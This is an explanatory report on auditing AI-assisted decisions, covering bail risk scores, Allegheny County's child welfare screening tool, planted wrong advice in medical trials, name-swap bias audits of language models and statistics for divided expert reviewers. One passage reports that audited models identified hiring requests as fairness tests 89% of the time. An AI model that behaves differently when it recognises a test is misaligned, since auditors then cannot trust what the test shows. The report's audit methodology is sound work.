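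Hanson also believed that he got better at guessing the scores in cases where he could not see them. The algebra still holds, but the comparison changes. If he had learned to apply the PSA's criteria himself, his decisions without the report were already partly AI-assisted, and the measured effect would be smaller than for a judge who had never seen a PSA report.

### Learning from records without an experiment

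Most deployers have records but have not run an experiment. Economists and computer scientists have developed ways to learn from these records by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive cases more or less at random, as in the asylum courts.

Suppose two judges each get 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 offend. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 offend. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues start with the lenient judge's 90 releases, because their outcomes are known. An algorithm picks the ten who look riskiest from their case records. If eight of those ten offended, detaining them would leave 80 people free and 10 offences, two fewer than under the strict judge. The algorithm would then have chosen the additional detentions better than the strict judge did, at the same release rate.

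This works only if the two judges get similar cases, which they won't if, for example, one of them sits at weekends, when police bring in different people. Crediting the result entirely to the algorithm also requires assuming that it would have detained the same ten people as the lenient judge. But that judge may have detained someone for threatening a witness in the corridor, information the algorithm would not have had. The method can test only rules that are stricter than the lenient judge, because there are no outcomes for the people that judge detained.

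In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City bail records to estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people. Some of that reduction requires releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes from those of released people with similar records. As with refused mortgage applicants, the estimate could be too optimistic if the judges had reasons that the records don't show.

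Another approach is to estimate π itself. In the example, releasing 90 people instead of 80 adds 6 offences, so linear extrapolation gives an estimate of 24 offences if all 100 were released. With π at 24, the formula for needless detentions gives 20 − 24 + 12 = 8 for the strict judge and 10 − 24 + 18 = 4 for the lenient one.

The straight-line extrapolation is the weak point, because the last ten people, whom even a lenient judge would not release, may be much more dangerous than the ten before them. π is 28 if all ten would offend and 18 if none would, so the strict judge's needless detentions could number anywhere from 4 to 14. This range would be narrower in a court where one judge releases nearly everyone, because fewer outcomes would have to be extrapolated.

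In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used differences between judges in this way to test whether judges who overrode a risk score did better than the score would have done. About 90% of the judges did worse, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so an average over all judges can hide a few whose overrides are worth keeping.

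But because all these judges had the score, the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it, only that most would have done better by following it more often. A judge may override the score badly and still make better decisions than before they had it. The method also assumes that the relationship between leniency and crime holds beyond the judges in the data, and that the judge's goal is to avoid misconduct. A judge who releases a single parent despite a high score may know the risk and accept it for the sake of the children.

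Ashesh Rambachan's test for prediction mistakes makes fewer assumptions about what judges want. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, he asks whether any consistent trade-off between crime and detention could explain a judge's decisions. Suppose 40% of the people a judge releases with a pending charge go on to offend, while outcomes under more lenient judges suggest that at most 30% of the people he detains without a pending charge would have offended. If he cares only about risk, he must be misjudging it, however much he minds crime, because he is releasing a riskier group than the one he detains.

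Rambachan found mistakes of this kind among at least 20% of New York City judges. To use the test, researchers must decide in advance which facts should matter only because they help to predict risk. If the judge had another reason to treat people with a pending charge more gently, his decisions would wrongly look like mistakes. A judge who passes the test may also be making many mistakes, because the bounds on what detained people would have done if released are often too wide to reveal them.

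These methods are useful for existing records, but a deployer who can still withhold the advice in some cases should do so. The Dane County calculation doesn't require fitting a straight line or guessing a judge's motives.

### One judge, one county and two kinds of mistake

One objection to the trial is that it mostly measured how the score affected Jason Hanson. He looked first at a person's record of missed court dates and paid less attention to the formula's recommendation, which he doubted was based on evidence. A judge who trusted the recommendation could make better or worse decisions. More hearings before Hanson would make the estimate more precise but would not show how other judges react.

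Dane County also differs from other counties in that both sides have a lawyer at every first hearing, and the judge can look up criminal records on a computer during it. The same printed report might help more where judges have less information.

A second objection is that an arrest is only a proxy outcome for a crime. Police miss many offences and sometimes arrest innocent people. In the invented example, detentions rise by four and recorded offences fall by one. If police detect only half of all offences, the true fall is two, and the advice has added two needless detentions instead of three. Where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, released people from those neighbourhoods will look more dangerous than they are.

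Wisconsin law says that bail should be only as high as needed to ensure that the person returns to court, and Greiner and colleagues report that the judge focused mainly on that risk. The published article nevertheless reports its main results for new arrests. It therefore treats bail as needless for a person who would have missed court but would not have been arrested again, although the judge may have followed the law exactly. An earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* repeats the analysis for missed court dates and finds no significant improvement either.

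The word "needless" is also less clear than it seems, because the method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even those who would have been arrested again on cash bail too. If Danser and colleagues are right that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people, much of the bail counted as correct achieved nothing.

Data cannot settle how bad a needless detention is compared with an offence. In the invented example, the advice prevents one offence and adds three needless detentions, so it is worth having only for someone who thinks an offence is more than three times as bad as a needless detention. The trial's estimates show increases in both kinds of mistake when the judge had the score, so they involve no such trade-off, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include one in either direction.

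The researchers calculated how much weight a needless bail decision must have, relative to a missed offender, before the data clearly show that the judge did better than the score alone. The minimum weight is 1.78 for new arrests, 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. It is so low for violent crime because only 5% of people were arrested for a violent offence, so almost all cash bail counts as needless by that measure. Many people would think a violent crime is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary bail payment, and at that weighting the data don't clearly show which did better. The data did not clearly show that the score did better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

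Dane County stopped randomising four years before the trial's final report came out. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the score for every eligible person in custody from 3 January 2020. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool the county uses. That may be a reasonable choice, since the trial found no clear harm and the judge liked having the PSA report. But without a comparison group, the county can no longer use this method to check whether the score helps a new judge or still works as the people coming through its courts change.

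## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County: what wrong scores do to decisions

The Dane County trial measured a score's influence by withholding it from the judge in half of the cases. A counterfactual audit can change the advice instead. A software fault did this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when it showed child welfare staff the wrong risk scores for some families. Staff often made decisions that fitted the correct score better than the one on the screen. This is good evidence that they were not following the tool blindly, but it does not show that they investigated the right families.

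### The hotline decision

The county runs a hotline for people who suspect child abuse or neglect. After each call, staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that the hotline received 15,768 referrals in 2017 and a typical one takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. A call screener gathers the available records and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. State law requires an investigation for the most serious allegations, so staff decide only the rest.

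Since August 2016, staff have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its first version drew on more than 100 facts about each child and family, from sources such as child welfare files and jail bookings. One statistical model estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance of a new referral within two years if it did not. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score for any child in the referral. A foster care score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although supervisors often overruled the requirement.

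The highest score, 20, means that a child's estimated risk is in the top 5%. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that courts remove fewer than half of the children with this score from their homes.

### Removal from home as a proxy for harm

The county wants to find children who are in danger, but it has no complete record of which children come to harm. The tool therefore predicts a proxy, removal from home. The county argues that removal is reasonably independent of its child welfare agency, because a judge decides after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. In *Better Together?*, a study of a similar tool in another county, Grimon and Mills (2025) call removal one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records.

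The ACLU objects that the tool influences the same agency actions it predicts. Suppose two families treat their children identically, but one has a long record with public services and gets a high score. Staff send an investigator to that family, the investigator finds grounds for removal, and the prediction counts as correct even if the removal was a mistake. Nobody visits the other family. Removal also has the same selective-labels problem as bail, because nobody learns whether a court would have removed a child from a family that the county did not investigate.

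In the tool's first years, investigators could not see the score, which partly protected the county against this feedback. The score could affect removals only by affecting who was investigated.

The best evidence for the proxy comes from hospitals, which do not use the tool. Among children with a foster care score of 20, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-harm or attempted suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1. The scores therefore track a real danger, but investigating the parents may not reduce it. The county says that many high-scoring children are older, with allegations that do not seem to staff like abuse or neglect, and that some of them may need other kinds of help.

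When the county introduced a second version of the tool in late 2018, it dropped the prediction of new referrals because those scores were less closely related to serious abuse and neglect. Allegheny County (2019) described the tool as predicting later foster care placement. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which makes it easy to forget that foster care placement is a proxy for harm.

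### What staff did with the wrong scores

Some scores were wrong because the tool's live database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the real values. A parent with several past jail bookings, for example, could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores from the corrected records and compared them with the scores that staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart.

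Among families with the same displayed score, investigation rates were quite different depending on the recalculated score, so staff were not simply following the screen.

| Displayed score | Recalculated score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" investigation | Any | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | Below the mandatory threshold | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
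| 11 to 15 | Same as displayed, or lower | Around 30% |

The 66% includes the families in the second row, so the rate for families who actually met the threshold was higher. Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated families with overestimated scores about as often as families with correct scores.

Staff could notice mistakes because they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would notice mistakes as well.

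The investigators' findings offer some support for the staff's choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, and to 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen the scores, but they may have relied on the same records as the hotline staff. There are no such findings for the families that staff decided not to investigate.

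### How much did the displayed score matter?

The table shows that staff used other information, but not how much the displayed score influenced them. Measuring this influence requires comparing similar families who had different scores on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues made one such comparison, among families whose recalculated score met the mandatory threshold. Staff investigated these families at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

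This result is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the share of families investigated, among those who met the threshold, rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. The researchers attribute the rise to the tool. But staff saw no warning for families whose scores were too low, so a warning cannot have prompted them to investigate those families. Perhaps the tool's introduction led staff to pay more attention to family history in general, or something else changed at the same time.

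The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one, because the fault affected families with particular kinds of records, and those families may have differed in other ways.

Another problem is that records change after a decision. If an investigation identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator, the family's recalculated score could rise *because* staff had investigated. Staff would then appear to have recognized that the original score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider such changes less important than the fault itself.

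Even a perfect recalculation gives only the score the tool should have displayed. A family can be safe with a correct score of 19 or unsafe with a correct score of 4. When staff overruled a wrong score, their decision matched the score the tool would have displayed if it had worked properly, but both could have been wrong about the family's safety.

Grimon and Mills came closer to measuring whether decisions improved. In a trial with 4,681 cases, they let teams of social workers consult a score that also predicted removal, but only for a randomly chosen group of families. They tracked hospital admissions, which the child welfare agency does not control. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer injury admissions, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall and no more of the high-scoring children. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score drew their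 attention to other facts, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. A deployer who measured only how often staff followed the score would have missed this benefit.

### Planting wrong advice

A deployer can show people advice it knows to be wrong and record what they do, rather than wait for a fault. Most published experiments of this kind are in medicine, where researchers can choose cases with an established answer.

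*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early example, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions they received were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists and cut accuracy among moderately experienced ones from 81.3% to 24.8%.

Experience may offer more protection in other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI warnings of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as normal without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with a false warning. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with and without the warning. With so few readers, one unusually careful or careless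 person could have changed these results considerably.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, and they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations.

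Doctors given normal advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with normal advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the gap in reasoning scores for them was about 28 points.

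Some of this gap may come from the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A doctor who would have misdiagnosed a case alone, but gets it right with good advice and wrong with bad advice, adds to the gap even though the bad advice did no damage. The trial establishes that the doctors depended on the advice, but separating damage from missed help would require a third group of doctors working without ChatGPT.

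The same caution applies to experiments that count how often people agree with wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, trainee doctors saw deliberately wrong AI interpretations. The researchers counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's mistake. Some trainees might have made the same mistake alone, so this count needs to be compared with their answers without the AI.

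### Planting advice when nobody knows the answer

A deployer without ground truth can still test whether people depend on the advice. Suppose hotline staff, as an exercise, decide again 400 closed cases that they did not originally handle. Each case shows a score of 5 or 18, chosen at random. If staff would investigate 40% of the cases showing a 5 and 55% of those showing an 18, the score determines the decision in at least 15% of cases. The true share could be larger, because some staff may react against the score and partly offset those who follow it.

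This exercise would also measure how often a bad summary changes a decision, which the Home Office's sample of asylum summaries did not show. But it could not show whether 40% or 55% was closer to the right rate of investigations. A large effect is not necessarily bad, because people who ignore all advice avoid its errors but get no benefit from it.

An audit's findings also depend on which scores it changes. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, often explaining that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context. An audit that changed scores only from 9 to 12 might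 find no influence on decisions and miss the effect of a wrong score of 20.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

People may catch a planted error because it is clumsier than a real one. They may also become suspicious if errors are unusually common, and in the Pakistani trial half of the cases contained one. Both problems would make an experiment understate the danger. Planted errors can also be more persuasive than real ones, which would make the experiment overstate the danger.

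Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors responded to an AI's own mistakes. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, then saw the AI's answers with cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer.

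Doctors abandoned their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. An experimenter who planted wrong answers without convincing citations could therefore overestimate how well doctors resist bad advice. The citations may not be the only cause, since doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in them.

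Deployers can make planted errors more realistic by basing them on real ones they have collected. The Home Office, for example, already has dozens of summaries that its specialists marked as failing. But collected errors leave out the mistakes nobody has noticed, which are probably the most convincing.

Participants may also behave differently because they know someone is watching. A doctor in a trial may check the advice more carefully than on a busy ward, or less carefully because no patient will suffer. The Allegheny data don't have this problem, because staff were handling real calls and nobody had told them that some scores were wrong. The problem remains in an exercise on closed cases, so the results are more reliable for comparing two ways of presenting the advice than for predicting how often errors get through in daily work.

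### Swapping a detail that should not matter

The other kind of counterfactual audit tests the AI instead of the person. The tester submits two copies of a case that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the applicant's name. Nobody needs to know the right decision, because it should be the same for both copies. Tests of a model's logical consistency rely on a similar idea.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran an audit of this kind on five recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied the names on job applications, credit files and emergency patients' records to suggest different races and genders. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number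 of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 in their favour.

A null result is informative only if the audit could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but the interval for an added gap of 0.10 included zero. The audit could therefore have missed small biases in triage.

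When candidates were identical except for their names, the models tied them every time. Asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. To get usable rankings, the researchers gave the candidates different qualifications and balanced these across the groups. The models then said, without being asked, that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

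One irrelevant detail, the order in which candidates were listed, did affect the rankings. The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places. This effect was at least as large as any the researchers measured for race or gender, although the difference was not statistically reliable. A deployer can remove this bias by shuffling the order.

Audit results from older models may not apply to newer ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models with paired résumés and found that GPT-3.5 favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Where newer models had a significant gap, it favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. A deployer should repeat the audit whenever its supplier changes the model.

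### What a name carries with it

A name can suggest social class or foreign birth as well as race, so a model that responds differently to two names may not be reacting to race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group produced only partly overlapping changes. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Testers can reduce this problem by using many names and several kinds of cue, and by measuring how much responses vary between names within the same group. For some purposes the exact cause matters little, since a lender should not give different advice because of an applicant's name, whatever the name suggests.

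A more serious limitation is that an AI can pass the test and still produce unequal results because of other facts it uses. The Allegheny tool does not use race, so changing a child's recorded race would not affect the score. Yet by the end of 2017, 47% of Black children had received a score of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. The county acknowledges that some of the tool's inputs, such as criminal justice history, may reflect institutional racial bias. The gap could also reflect real differences in risk, and swapping one detail cannot distinguish between these explanations.

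Passing a name-swap test does not make the advice right, since a model that rejected every application would also pass. Even when swapping the name changes the advice, the person who receives it may make the same decision either way, so a deployer also needs to test how the advice affects that person's decisions.

### Testing without harming anyone

De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would be unethical to study wrong scores in a randomised trial on live calls. A score set too low could leave a child in danger, and one set too high could put a family through a needless investigation. Asking staff for a provisional decision after seeing the wrong score, then revealing the correct one, would reduce the risk but not remove it, because people may stick to their first view. This procedure could also teach staff to distrust correct scores.

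Testers can plant errors more safely in closed cases, and they can swap details on copies of files without affecting anyone's application. In live cases, a deployer that does not know whether the advice helps can randomly withhold it, as Grimon and Mills did.

Deployers can also learn from accidental errors if they keep the right records. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault, so they relied on the stored scores that staff had seen. The county has since begun building an automated check for unexpected changes in the tool's inputs. A deployer that saves every displayed score and regularly recalculates a sample can find such faults sooner, and then check which families' decisions need review.

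## Specialists who disagree: measuring medical AI against divided experts

Experimenters who plant wrong advice usually choose cases with a known answer. For much medical advice, the nearest thing to a known answer is a specialist's opinion, and specialists may disagree. A deployer who asks two doctors to review AI-assisted decisions therefore has to work out why they disagree. One doctor may have misread the file, the file may lack something they both needed, or they may have different ideas of what a good decision is.

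### How much agreement is due to chance

Suppose two doctors review the same 100 AI-assisted decisions.

| | Doctor B: right | Doctor B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: right** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Doctor A: wrong** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 decisions, which sounds impressive. But each doctor calls 90% of decisions right, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, p₀, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

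κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If each doctor judged half of the decisions to be wrong and the two still agreed on 90% of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. A deployer whose system rarely errs should therefore expect a modest kappa even from careful reviewers.

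In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked two oncologists to assess proposed treatments for 50 invented lung cancer patients. The oncologists could call a treatment supported, partially supported or unsupported, or say they had too little information. They agreed on 34 cases (68%). Kappa was 0.553, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 28% of cases.

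### Slips, missing information and different standards

A slip is a mistake that the same person might not make on another day. Researchers can measure slips by showing the same person the same case twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies. For samples with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, the pathologists agreed with their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

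Borgohain and Mariathas studied missing information. HealthBench, a set of health conversations for testing language models, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's reply met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged each reply against each criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Because physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, this corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.37.

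Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by kind of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% where the user had left out information or asked an ambiguous question, 13.4% where medicine has no clear answer, and 13.2% where there was no particular uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear, and so agree on whether a reply admits it, but have to guess at facts the user did not mention.

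Missing information still accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, explain only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. About 82% of that variation remains unexplained by either the physician or the criterion. Some of it is probably accidental error, but how much is unknown because no physician judged the same case twice.

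*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of differing professional standards. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts and psychosis. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum. A low value can arise partly because the replies were similar in quality, which leaves few real differences for raters to agree on.

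The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply was clear about the AI's limits. Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 0 means chance-level agreement, was −0.20 for this quality. Expert C scored 92% of replies 2, including 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A scored 4. In interviews, Expert C explained that a high score required the reply to say explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their scores differed because they applied different standards, not because either had misread the replies, so a second reading would have produced the same scores.

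Three people are too few to show how common such differences are among psychiatrists, and Jafari and colleagues present their result only as proof that the differences exist. But the differences extended to serious matters, with scores varying more for replies about suicidal thoughts than for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

These sources of disagreement overlap. Seven of the oncologists' 16 disagreements concerned patients whose files lacked information, such as earlier treatments. One oncologist refused to judge the treatment without that information, while the other accepted the genetic evidence as enough. The missing information led to these disagreements, but so did the oncologists' different standards for how much a doctor needs to know.

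### When to force a consensus

Voting works well against slips. If three reviewers each slip independently on 10% of cases, at least two of them will be wrong on only 2.8%. Discussion can work too, because a reviewer who overlooked a test result will usually change their mind when a colleague points it out.

A vote cannot supply missing information. Three physicians who do not know a patient's age may all guess that the patient is an adult, and their agreement would hide that they were guessing. It is more useful to send the case back for the missing detail, or to record that nobody can judge it.

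When experts apply different standards, forcing a consensus hides their disagreement. If Expert A scores a reply 4 and Expert C scores it 2, the average is 3, which reflects neither view. A third expert could break the tie, but Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's answer is only one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might give a different answer. Jafari and colleagues add that agreement reached through longer discussion may measure the group's pressure to conform, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

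They may be too pessimistic about rules. If a hospital decided that its chatbot must always state that it is an AI, both psychiatrists could check replies against that rule. Their agreement would be real, but only about whether the chatbot follows hospital policy. Someone would still have to defend the policy to patients who find the reminders cold.

Differences in experts' standards matter less when a deployer compares decisions made with and without AI, provided the same experts rate both groups, because Expert C's strictness then lowers both scores. But the experts can still disagree about whether a change makes the replies better or worse. If an update added a reminder to every reply, Expert C's scores would rise, while a colleague who worries about driving patients away might score the replies lower. The average of the two could show no change, so the deployer should look at each expert's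 results separately.

Averaging or voting also discards how divided the experts were. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) address this problem in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, using photographs of skin conditions. Each dermatologist listed the conditions that might explain a photograph. Stutz and colleagues treat these lists as evidence about how probable each condition is, instead of following the usual practice of merging them into a single correct answer. They generate many sets of probabilities that fit the experts' answers, score the AI against each set and average the results.

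In a simplified case, two dermatologists diagnose eczema and one diagnoses psoriasis. An AI that answers eczema gets full marks if the majority opinion is treated as the truth. If the probability of eczema is instead taken to be about two thirds, the AI should get about two thirds of a mark, with a wide margin of error because there are only three opinions. Stutz and colleagues found significant uncertainty in a large part of their data. The usual method severely overestimated the AI's performance, and some measures changed by several percentage points.

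The same problem can make an AI's uncertainty estimates unreliable. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) describes a method that lists several possible skin conditions, with a target of including the expert diagnosis 72% of the time. When developers tuned the method on majority labels, it fell short of that target by 10% on average.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

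If disagreements come mainly from slips, statisticians can estimate how often reviewers are wrong without knowing which decisions were right. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how for two medical tests, and the same method works for two reviewers who flag decisions that look wrong.

Two reviewers, A and B, leave five unknowns: each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of decisions that are wrong. Their reviews sort the decisions into four groups: both flag, only A flags, only B flags, and neither flags. The four shares must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. Adding a second population of cases with a different error rate provides three more independent shares and introduces only one more unknown.

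| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivities | 2 | 2 |
| Specificities | 2 | 2 |
| Error rates | 1 | 2 |
| **Total unknowns** | **5** | **6** |
| **Independent numbers observed** | **3** | **6** |

Suppose the reviewers check 1,000 routine decisions and 1,000 complex ones, with these results:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
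| Routine cases | 58 | 102 | 102 | 738 |
| Complex cases | 154 | 126 | 126 | 594 |

Solving the six equations gives error rates of 10% for routine cases and 30% for complex ones, and a sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90% for both reviewers. The first cell, for example, is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.058, or 58 decisions in 1,000.

The calculation needs several assumptions. The error rates must differ between the two populations, because otherwise the second gives the same equations as the first. Each reviewer must be equally accurate in both populations, which is doubtful if complex cases are harder to check. The reviewers must do better than chance, because the equations have a second solution with right and wrong swapped. Finally, their mistakes must be independent, so that when A misses an error, B is no more likely than usual to miss it.

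With three reviewers, one population is enough, because there are seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and one error rate) and the eight possible combinations of flags provide seven independent frequencies.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 for larger panels, in which each reviewer may see only some of the cases. It starts with a provisional answer for every case, such as the majority view. It then estimates each reviewer's error rates as if those answers were true, and uses them to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving reliable reviewers more weight. These two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

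Weighting reviewers by accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose two reviewers who are right 60% of the time call a decision wrong, and one who is right 90% of the time calls it right. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the decision is wrong are (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, which is a probability of 20%.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each case has one true answer and that reviewers differ only in how often they miss it. Applied to the psychiatrists' scores, it could treat Expert C's stricter standard as inaccuracy and give C's scores less weight. The method therefore suits disagreements caused by mistakes, and a deployer should find out why reviewers disagree before using it.

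### When reviewers miss the same errors

The flags in the example fit error rates of 10% and 30%, but they fit rates of 20% and 60% just as well if both reviewers are blind to the same half of the errors. The reviewers would flag decisions with those errors only as often as they flag correct ones, so the equations would count them as correct. The reviewers' true sensitivity would be 40% instead of 70%, but every number in the table would be the same.

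AI advice can cause both reviewers to miss the same error, for example when they both rely on an AI summary that leaves out a patient's drug allergy. If AI raises the error rate from 5% to 8% but causes both reviewers to miss half of the errors in the AI-assisted group, the method will estimate that the rate fell from 5% to 4%.

Adding reviewers who have read the same summary does not solve the problem. If only one of ten notices the allergy, Dawid and Skene's method will usually accept the other nine's answer and may rate the careful reviewer as less reliable. Replacing the reviewers with several AI models is also risky, because models often share mistakes.

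Shared advice could have a large effect. If two radiologists saw the same wrong suggestion and each was right only 19.8% of the time, as the inexperienced readers were in the mammography experiment, both would be wrong in at least 60% of cases.

Experts also make the same mistakes as each other when they have had no advice, because some cases are hard for everybody. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of image-recognition model to identify skin conditions. All five were wrong about the same 823 images. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have overlapped on about three images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then examined 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every model had got right, without seeing the models' answers.

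| | Images all models got right | Images all models got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' accuracy | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Kappa between dermatologists and the recorded diagnosis | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Kappa among the dermatologists | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Wrong labels probably do not explain the gap, because laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed most of the diagnoses whose source the researchers could trace. Blurred photographs explain part of it. The comparison exaggerates the difference between typical images because it uses the models' clearest failures and clearest successes. Still, a dermatologist and an AI looking at the same blurred photograph are not independent checks on each other.

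The dermatologists also agreed less on the difficult images, so their disagreement gave some warning of possible errors. That warning may disappear once AI has advised them all, since they could then agree on the same wrong diagnosis. Hiding the AI's output from reviewers removes this cause of shared mistakes. For cases that are hard for everyone, a deployer needs a check that uses evidence other than the photograph, such as a tissue sample.

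### Patients whose treatment ended

Experts sometimes have to judge an outcome that never happened. After a cardiac arrest, lack of oxygen can injure the brain and leave the patient in a coma. If doctors expect no recovery, the family may agree to end life support, and the patient dies. Nobody then learns whether the patient would have woken up. This is the selective labels problem again, and a death that the prediction helped cause can seem to confirm it.

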